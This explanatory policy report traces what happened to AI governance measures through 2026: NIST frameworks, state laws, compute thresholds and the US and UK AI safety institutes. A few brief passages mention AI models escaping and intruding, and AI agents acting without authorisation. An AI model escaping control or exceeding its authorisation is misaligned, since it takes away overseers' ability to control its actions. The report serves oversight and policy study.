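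It has four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) calls govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that wants software to score loan applications might apply them as follows:

- **Govern:** the bank decides who answers for the software and who may switch it off. This function applies to the whole organisation.
- **Map:** staff write down what the software is for, whom it affects and how it could go wrong.
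- **Measure:** they test how often it errs, and whether it errs more often for some groups of applicants.
- **Manage:** they rank the risks they have found and decide which to fix, which to accept and whether to use the software at all.

The framework sets no acceptable error rate. A bank that measured a serious disparity, recorded it and accepted it could claim to have carried out all four functions.

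Biden's 2023 order told NIST to write a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The Generative AI Profile, released in July 2024, describes twelve risks, from help with making biological weapons to confident falsehoods, and suggests actions against each. NIST still publishes the profile, although Trump revoked the order that required it and no statute specifically does.

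In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the main framework. Obvious candidates for removal include the govern function's category on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, and the measure function's provision on assessing environmental impact. The Generative AI Profile, which the plan did not mention, contains the main treatment of misinformation, under the heading "information integrity".

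The statute limits how far NIST can go, because it requires the framework to set out common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including "fairness, bias, ethics". NIST may delete the phrase "diversity, equity, and inclusion", but a framework with nothing on bias would not meet that requirement. NIST could still write very little on the subject, as OMB did when it rewrote its memo on the government's own AI.

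NIST has been slow to produce the revision. In June 2026 it wrote on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that version 1.0 "is being revised". In August, 13 months after the Action Plan, NIST still described the new version as in progress, above the unchanged 2023 summary, which refers to equity and harmful bias. NIST does not seem to have published a revised text by early December. Companies that use the framework know which subjects the White House wants removed, but not which of their procedures the new version will still support.

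Other work has continued on the basis of the old text. In April 2026 NIST proposed a new profile for critical infrastructure. In August it published a draft method for evaluating AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), which starts from the older framework's call for testing. Trump's "Super Intelligence" order has changed titles more than substance here. NIST retitled its AI topic page "Super intelligence" within a day or so of the order, but the page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" by name. In November NIST (2026) issued the latest draft of its catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems as a "Super Intelligence" report.

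A government could also let the framework decay without withdrawing it. The statute authorises money for NIST's AI standards work only up to fiscal year 2025, for which it authorised $93.7 million. Congress can keep funding the work from NIST's general budget, and the duty to update the framework has no end date. But AI changes so fast that the framework needs regular attention. If NIST neglected it after posting it in 2023, the framework would still exist but be of little use to anyone.

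### How a voluntary standard acquires force

Government purchasing is one way a technical standard can spread to companies. When Trump ordered federal agencies to use the Cybersecurity Framework, WilmerHale's *President Trump Issues Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2017) warned contractors that agencies might pass the requirement on to them. The AI Risk Management Framework has had no such order. In May 2026, after offering an earlier version in 2024, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a House bill, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026). The bill would put the requirement in statute, which would be harder to undo than an executive order.

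Private contracts work the same way, and they do not depend on who is president. A large buyer that has adopted a standard can ask its suppliers to show that they meet it, and a supplier that wants the business has little choice but to do so.

Courts may use a standard even if no one has agreed to it. An injured person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a published standard helps the court decide what counts as reasonable care. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* cites *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five*, a South Carolina appeal from 2000 over a child hurt on a school's monkey bars. The court treated industry standards as often "highly probative" of the care a defendant owes. By the same reasoning, someone harmed by the bank's loan software could point out that the bank never tested it as NIST recommends.

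Fryc goes further and says that courts are "already using" frameworks like NIST's in this way, but the cases he cites do not establish that. The ones in which standards mattered concern products and premises, such as playground equipment, cars and tyres, and no court in them applied an AI framework. His argument about what courts are likely to do is sound as a prediction, since judges have relied on voluntary standards for decades. Following a standard is also not a complete defence. Courts have awarded punitive damages against manufacturers that met industry standards but knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people about it.

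Some states have written standards into law. Texas passed its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in 2025, with eight Republican and four Democratic sponsors according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025). The law bans certain uses of AI, such as building a system with the sole intent of infringing someone's constitutional rights. Its safe harbour clause, in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, protects a defendant from liability if it both "substantially complies with the most recent version of" NIST's Generative AI Profile, or another recognised framework, and finds its own violation through an internal review. Law firms often describe the clause more broadly. For example, Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* treats compliance with the profile as a defence on its own.

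The Texas clause gave legal effect to a document that NIST wrote on Biden's orders, even though Trump had revoked those orders a few months earlier. But the words "most recent version" tie the defence to whatever NIST publishes next. If the administration has the profile cut down, Texas companies will have less to comply with, without any vote by the Texas legislature. The clause would still offer a defence if the profile were withdrawn, because a company could rely on another framework. Its practical value is probably modest, since a company that did not intend to do something the law forbids has little need of a defence.

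Colorado initially went further than Texas. Its 2024 AI Act required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to run a risk-management programme in line with NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that such a programme would also have helped a company show it had taken reasonable care. Legislators repealed the Act in May 2026, before these duties took effect. The replacement drops the programme, the duty of reasonable care and the defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. LawFuel reports that it passed 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate.

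A change of government does not explain why Colorado stopped requiring the framework. Jared Polis, a Democrat, was governor both when the state adopted the Act and when it repealed it, and NIST was still publishing the framework under Trump at the time of the repeal. The repeal removed one of the framework's legal supports but did not otherwise affect it.

Other states' laws refer to standards without naming a specific one. California requires large developers to publish whether and how they use national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and New York has a similar rule. These laws survive the loss of any particular standard, but they also let developers choose which standards to follow, and a company may be able to comply by reporting that it follows very little.

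### Standards made outside any one government

ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to two international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which published it in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to control its AI. Unlike with NIST's framework, an outside auditor can certify an organisation against the standard after an inspection, and returns at intervals to check again. The certificate covers how the organisation manages its AI and does not guarantee that a particular model is safe.

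ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. They vote on whether to publish a standard and later on whether to keep, revise or withdraw it, so no single government can have a passage removed. The American member, the American National Standards Institute, is a private organisation. A president who disliked ISO/IEC 42001 could keep it out of federal contracts but could not change its text.

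European harmonised standards come from similar bodies but are tied much more closely to the law. The European Commission asks two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards that spell out what the AI Act requires. Once the Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's official journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in some other way, but it must then prove compliance without that presumption.

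The makers of these standards are far removed from ordinary politics, as Brexit shows. Britain left the EU in 2020, but its national standards body remained a member of both associations. British experts can therefore work on standards for the AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024.

| Standard | Who writes it | What one government can do to it | Main source of legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework | NIST | A president can have it rewritten or stopped | The 2017 order, for federal agencies |
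| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | A president can have it rewritten, but the statute requires one | State laws and, potentially, court standards of care |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | National standards bodies through ISO and its partner | Refuse to use it | Contracts |
| European harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC | Very little, although the Commission can withhold or remove legal effect | The EU AI Act |

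If the EU repealed the relevant parts of the AI Act, the harmonised standards would lose their legal effect and become ordinary voluntary documents, despite the independence of the bodies that write them. Writing the standards is also slow because so many parties must agree. The standards the Commission had requested were not ready by its first deadline, April 2025, and in November 2025 it cited their absence as a reason for proposing to postpone some of the Act's main duties.

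ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard, could not fill the gap because it requires an organisation to manage AI risks in light of its own objectives, whereas the Act requires protection of people's health, safety and fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC therefore set out to write a separate standard on quality management.

### Do companies follow the standards, and does it change what they do?

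Evidence on adoption is thin and mostly comes from people with something to gain. The day after NIST released its AI framework, Andrew Burt, co-founder of the AI law firm BNH.ai, told AIwire (2023) that the framework's voluntary status was part of its advantage, but that he still thought it was "going to set the standard". At a congressional hearing in June 2025, a witness named Shah said NIST's guidelines contain many recommendations "that we actually follow", according to News From The States. Neither remark shows how many companies use the framework or what they would have done without it.

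The older framework has existed longer, but the government collected few figures on its use. Obama's order required yearly reports on whether the operators of the most critical infrastructure were taking part. In February 2020, six years after the first edition, GAO found that most of the responsible agencies still had no method for determining how widely their sectors had adopted the framework. Organisations that GAO interviewed reported improvements of varying size.

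The nearest good evidence on conduct comes from environmental regulation. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied American industrial facilities and ISO 14001, an environmental standard that certifies management systems much as ISO/IEC 42001 does. Certified facilities reduced their pollution more than others. That result is encouraging for AI, but the researchers could check the effect of certification because regulators were already measuring pollution. Nobody has a comparable measure of harm from AI systems across companies.

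Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 but was still one of the three developers that disclosed model escapes and intrusions in 2026. The standard may have prevented worse incidents, helped the company notice these, or made no difference. One company's history is not enough to tell.

### Do standards last because they ask so little?

A sceptic could explain this record by saying that few people have reason to oppose the standards. Like the statutory definition of AI, they impose no obligations, and they are vague enough to let each organisation set its own limits. Companies also help to write them, so they probably contain little that companies would pay lobbyists to remove. The 2014 statute requires the cybersecurity work to be "industry-led", and the AI statute forbids NIST from requiring particular products. In Europe, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory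 (2025) found in *Bias Baked In* that more than half the members of the committee writing the AI standards came from companies or consultancies.

Colorado fits this explanation well. The AI framework met little opposition as advice, but when Colorado required companies to act on it, the requirement ended before it took effect. Texas used the same body of work only to protect companies, and that law is in force. The only part of the framework that a new administration has tried to remove is also the part that takes a position on disputed questions.

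Defenders of standards can reasonably reply to the criticism of vagueness that a general framework is meant to sit above more detailed documents, which experts can replace as the technology changes. The October 2026 practices on AI agents are fairly specific. They advise developers to restrict an agent's network access to an approved list where possible, and to use each computing environment once and then discard it. The practices are organised using the Cybersecurity Framework's general categories, but it would have been foolish to write such detail into the framework in 2014.

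Industry involvement is harder to defend, although it has uses. Company engineers know things that officials do not, and firms that have built their procedures around a standard have a reason to oppose its removal. Their support protects the standard but limits its demands to what they will accept. Fair Observer's *Even Under Trump, AI Governance Is Here to Stay* (2025) correctly predicted that NIST's work with industry would "endure in some form". It also argued that the government needs binding rules as a backstop, because some companies may ignore private initiatives.

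The Cybersecurity Framework is a partial counterexample to the sceptic's view. A 2017 order made it mandatory for federal agencies, and it has remained so under two later administrations. But federal agencies cannot lobby Congress or sue the president as companies can, and no American AI standard has yet imposed a costly duty on private companies and then survived a change of government.

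## Have compute thresholds survived?

Biden's 2023 order applied its reporting duties to AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those duties ended with the order, but California, New York and South Korea have since adopted the same threshold in their own rules, with different duties. The EU uses a lower threshold of 10^25. Both thresholds are still in force, but changes in how developers build models are making them less reliable for identifying the most capable ones.

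### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Models generally improve as developers use more computation to train them, and the improvement is fairly predictable. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also gives practical reasons for using computation as a proxy for ability: people can count and detect it, suppliers can withhold it, and only a few companies make the chips.

California wanted similar qualities when it ordered yearly reviews of its threshold. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) tells reviewers to look for definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. If possible, developers should also know before training whether the law will cover them. Verification is the weak point because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments still have no independent technical means of checking the figures that developers report.

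### How to estimate it

The usual estimate of training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

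6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches Meta's reported figure, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reproduces. The model's training compute is nearly four times the EU threshold but only 38% of the American one.

The estimate for a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, depends on which parameters are counted. The EU's method counts only the active ones, as *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, explains. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so this method gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above it.

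A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For one short stage of training, the *Thomson* developers multiplied 16 chips by 10,674 seconds, 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second and 30%, which gives 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP. They put the total for their largest model at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if every chip had run at top speed throughout, the total would have been 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so they could be confident that the model was below the EU's threshold. A company much closer to a threshold would need to be more careful about its assumptions.

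### How 10^26 moved from Washington to the states and Seoul

The White House meant the threshold of 10^26 operations as a stopgap until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria. Biden's order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, and a threshold of 10^20 operations a second for computing clusters. A cluster of that size would need more than 11 days to perform 10^26 operations.

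Two other federal documents used 10^26. Commerce's draft reporting rule used it but was never adopted. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, used it in its controls on closed model weights.

California's 2025 law sets the threshold for a frontier model at "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Biden's order contains exactly the same phrase, so the drafters almost certainly copied it, directly or through another bill. The law therefore counts as migration, but the copying began before the order was revoked. California legislators used 10^26 in SB 1047, a bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, when Biden was still president.

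New York's first version was more complicated. Under the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, a frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. In 2026 legislators replaced that text with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which has almost the same definitions as California's and takes effect in January 2027. New York has begun registering the companies the law will cover, according to a Korean news report by 김 (2026), *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*.

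South Korea put the figure in the decree that implements its AI Basic Act. Its government said it had considered foreign practice, including the American 10^26 standard. Korean officials published their draft in September 2025, eight months after the American government dropped that standard.

Senators from both parties proposed a threshold of 10^26 in the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024, which lapsed at the end of that Congress. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, used the same threshold in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which has not become law. Their bill would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme.

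| | Training compute | Does later training count? | Other tests | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | More than 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Not mentioned | None under the interim criteria | Commerce Department |
| California | More than 10^26 | Yes, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | Legislature |
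| New York, 2026 text | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Legislature |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 | Total is cumulative | State of the art, and potential for serious, widespread impact | Government, by decree |
| EU | More than 10^25 | Yes, including fine-tuning | None, but a developer can contest the presumption | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |

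### What the differences in wording do

Developers do a growing share of their training after the first long run. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model with further examples, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers. Biden's order did not specify whether this work counted towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. California and New York count it, along with any other "material modifications". If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model is a frontier model in both states.

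The rules are less clear when one company modifies another's model. The state definitions count the computing power used in the original training run as well as in later work, so a lightly altered copy of a very large model would still be a frontier model. But a "frontier developer" is someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power, so a small firm that only made the light alterations seems to escape the duties. Under South Korea's guidelines, by contrast, a firm may take on the original developer's responsibilities if it retrains at least a third of the parameters or makes certain other substantial changes, according to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

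In California and New York, a frontier developer's duties depend on the revenue test. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model and report serious safety incidents. Only a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of its risk assessments. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators introduced this lighter treatment for smaller companies while amending California's bill.

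New York's original law defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, so it would have covered a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no revenue. The amendment replaced that test with California's, which is based on revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. This made the two states' laws more consistent, but computing expenditure is a better measure than revenue of what a young company can build.

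South Korea's safety duties don't depend on a company's revenue. Revenue thresholds there determine only whether a foreign company must appoint a local representative. Meeting the compute threshold alone doesn't trigger the safety duties either, because a model must meet all three criteria in the table. The draft decree described in Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* left the other criteria to a notice from the science minister, who could presumably revise them without changing the law.

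Several English accounts give the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", but the draft decree refers to cumulative computation. A computer running at 10^26 operations per second would be as fast as a million of the large clusters in Biden's order.

### The European line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the Act's preamble, that total includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, in addition to meeting the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

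EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, less than two months after Biden signed his order. Their figure was a tenth of Biden's, so they borrowed at most the idea of using a compute threshold. The Commission said at the time that the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

Article 51(3) of the Act lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. This makes the threshold much easier to change than the rest of the Act. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically, and notes that the Act has no formula for automatic adjustment. The Commission does not seem to have used its power. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still gave 10^25 as the threshold in force.

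Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would align it with California's and South Korea's. It would also remove the presumption from Llama 3.1-405B and, by the research group Epoch AI's estimates, from GPT-4 and GPT-5. Some of these models are well behind today's best, so there is a case for dropping the presumption for them. But a threshold that excludes GPT-5 would also exclude any newer, more capable model trained with the same amount of compute.

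### How a threshold becomes obsolete

As computing gets cheaper, more models exceed a fixed threshold. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, compared with the one or two that the Commission had named 18 months earlier. It estimated that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 had passed 10^26 FLOP by July 2025. The totals must be higher now, but nobody outside the companies can count exactly because developers often don't publish their training compute.

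Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They also tested a relative threshold, which covered any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far and would capture 14 to 16 models a year. But a company might not know in advance whether a rival's larger run would push its own model below that threshold.

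South Korea's officials believed in January 2026 that no existing model met their criteria, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. This seems inconsistent with the estimates for Grok, unless the officials doubted those figures or thought Grok failed one of the other two tests. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that Korea set a high threshold so that the law would apply to as few companies as possible.

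At the same time, the thresholds miss more of the capable models, because developers are learning to do more with less computation. In a 2024 study, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that pace had continued from October 2023, when Biden signed his order, to December 2026, the requirement would have halved nearly five times, and a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model from 2023 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the EU's threshold. The estimate is uncertain and comes from data up to 2023, but even a considerably slower pace would weaken a fixed threshold within a few years.

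Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025, with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5 already fell outside the definition of a frontier model that Newsom signed into law the following month.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation to produce them. The model may reason for longer, or generate many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in a model that does this. It found that the American order and the EU's threshold did not count this computation. California's and New York's definitions don't count it either.

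*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a measure that adds the logarithms of training and usage compute, each with a weight. With equal weights, a developer who cut training compute tenfold and increased usage compute tenfold would keep the same score. This measure would probably track a model's ability better than training compute alone, though the paper calls it imperfect. Users largely decide how long a model works on their questions, so the developer could not know the score before training. Being able to know it in advance was one of the main attractions of counting only training compute.

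Developers can also avoid a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. The small model keeps much of the large one's ability but takes a fraction of the computation to train. New York's original law explicitly covered distilled versions of frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Legislators removed that clause when they adopted California's definitions. If a company now distilled a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations into one trained with 10^24, the smaller model would probably not count as a frontier model, although California and New York could still regulate the company because of the larger one.

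### From computation to capability

Federal policy has moved from counting computation to testing capability, with the classified hacking benchmark in Trump's June 2026 order. The export controls on two Anthropic models that month used no general test. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, a senior South Korean AI policy official, cited the restriction on Mythos 5 as a warning that such controls could return at any time.

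ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a critique by an American technology think tank, calls Korea's compute threshold blunt and prefers oversight based on performance. Performance tests can catch a small, distilled or unusually efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But the results depend on which abilities the testers look for and how hard they try, and a government that relies only on tests learns nothing about a model until a testable version exists.

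Most of the laws combine the two approaches. California uses computation to decide which companies the law covers, then requires the large ones to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess their models against them. This is reasonable because measuring computation takes less work than testing capabilities, but it fails if a dangerous model falls below the compute threshold.

### Why the thresholds for chips lasted

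US export controls have used numerical thresholds for AI chips since October 2022. The main measure, now called total processing performance, multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992. The Biden administration set the threshold at 4,800, just below the A100's score.

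At first, the export controls covered a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia reduced that speed to 400 in the A800, a version for China that it could sell without a licence. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the data-exchange test, kept the performance threshold of 4,800 and added limits for less powerful chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368, just under a lower threshold of 2,400.

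The policy on sales to China then changed several times under Trump. His administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December Trump said he would permit sales of the more powerful H200, which scores about 15,800. In January 2026 BIS carried this out by replacing its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips that score below 21,000 and meet a limit on memory speed. The 4,800 threshold still determined which chips needed a licence.

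Technical change makes a fixed chip threshold stricter in practice, because more products exceed it each year and chip makers have no equivalent of distillation. The chips in the *Thomson* example score about 36,000, seven and a half times the original threshold. Officials who want to allow more sales can relax the licensing policy for chips above the threshold without changing it.

The chip thresholds also had stronger legal and political support than the reporting duties for developers. They were in final regulations under export-control law, and both parties wanted some limit on China's access to chips. Officials who disagreed about how much to sell still needed a common way to describe the chips.

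A compute threshold also survived in federal law, perhaps for a similar reason. The Treasury's rules on American investment in China, which took effect on 2 January 2025, prohibit investment in companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. They rest on a different Biden order from the one that Trump revoked on his first day, and in December 2025 Congress gave the investment programme a statutory basis. So the new administration rejected the duties that Biden had imposed on American developers without rejecting training compute as a measure.

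### The number, the method or the duty?

The method of measuring training compute has survived best. American states, South Korea and the EU all use it to decide which developers have extra duties, and even people who dispute the right threshold accept compute as the measure. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four contain compute thresholds, which range from 10^22 FLOP for the start of regulation to 10^27 for an outright ban.

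The 10^26 threshold has formally survived, and California and New York have also kept its wording. But in 2023 it was higher than the compute used to train any known model, and officials expected to replace it with something better. The laws that followed have made it harder to change than Biden's order did, since California's reviewers can only recommend a new figure to the legislature. Their first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The state laws dropped the lower threshold for biological models, though specialised biological models can be dangerous at much smaller sizes.

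The original reporting duty has not survived. California's law requires developers to publish safety documents and report incidents, and requires large developers to submit confidential summaries of the risks of using models internally. Unlike Biden's order, it does not require notice of a planned training run or the location of a computing cluster. South Korea asks developers to submit documents on their safety measures within three months of determining that a model meets its criteria.

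The closest surviving equivalent is in the EU, where a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP of training compute or learning that it will, so notice can come before training ends. But the EU wrote this duty into law while Biden's order was still in force, so it does not show that the American duty moved to the EU.

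## What happened to the AI safety institutes and the word "safety"?

The American and British governments each founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most capable AI models. Both still run such tests, but neither has "safety" in its name now. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the autumn of 2026 it was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

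### The American institute

Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, set up the US institute inside NIST within days of his order on AI. On 29 August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models, according to the reference site EA Crux Project. It and the British institute then tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

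The institute survived Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 because the Commerce Department had created it by its own decision. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month. In June, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave it a new name and mission. In the announcement, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The word "safety" appears there only as part of the institute's old name.

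Lutnick kept the institute's main tasks of making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating their models and writing guidelines. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also gave it work to help the United States compete with other countries, including assessing rivals' AI systems for back doors and resisting foreign regulation of American technology. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the new focus and said the challenge for lawmakers was now to give the centre enough resources and authority.

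The second renaming followed Trump's "Super Intelligence" order and changed even less. The mission on the web page of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The centre's leadership has been much less stable than its mission. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that the replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The centre still had no permanent director in November. Other staff have left too, but there is no reliable public count of those who remain.

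The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and no more than Congress allowed it in 2024. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January 2026 that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Because the arrangement is informal, outsiders would struggle to tell who is right.

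The same report's claim that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too broad. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August, and the October practices for handling AI agents that act without authorisation. On 24 November it added *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI. But members of Congress had reason to ask in August why the centre no longer released reports on how safely certain systems perform. It published its tests of two American models in late 2024, but nearly all the models it has publicly assessed by name since then are Chinese.

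### The British institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the British institute, which kept its name when Labour took office in July 2024. Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it seven months later. He said the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He also said its work would not change. Ian Hogarth, its chair since the beginning, stayed on and said it had focused on security from the start.

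UK AISI's earlier publications mostly support Hogarth. In May 2024, under its old name, the institute reported tests of models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, their ability to act as agents, and how well their safeguards worked. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute treats its testing as continuous across the renaming, dating its evaluations of frontier systems from November 2023.

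| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Changed twice | Changed once, keeping the initials AISI |
| Mission | Model testing kept, with more emphasis on security and foreign competition | Model testing kept, with bias and free speech excluded |
| People | Staff departures; no permanent director since July 2026 | Founding chair stayed through the renaming |
| Testing agreements | Continued, with Microsoft added in 2026 | Continued, with more companies added |
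| Published work | Guidance continues; named assessments now mostly cover Chinese models | Continues, on a wide range of risks |
| Basis in statute | None | None |

The testing agreements are the best evidence that the institutes' work survived in practice, because they depend on companies continuing to cooperate. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes new partnerships with both institutes. UK AISI has added a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and the British government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute.

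The two institutes also still test models together. In July 2026 they examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. The testers ran the closed American models with some safeguards switched off, and they almost certainly needed the developers' help to do so. So a year after CAISI took its new name, the companies were still giving the governments more access than ordinary customers get.

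### The network and the summits

The word "safety" disappeared from the summits' titles before Trump returned to office. Sunak called the first one, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second in May 2024 as the AI Seoul Summit and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. France held an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India an AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Biden was still president during the Seoul summit, so American politics can't explain the first change. The hosts probably wanted a broader agenda that would appeal to more countries. The word was still used at Seoul, where companies signed the "Frontier AI Safety Commitments".

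By the Paris summit, the American government was openly hostile to the word "safety". Vice-president JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Kyle renamed the British institute three days after the summit ended. The timing suggests that he wanted to stay close to Washington, though he did not give that as a reason. If that was his reason, an American election helped to end a name that had survived Britain's own change of government.

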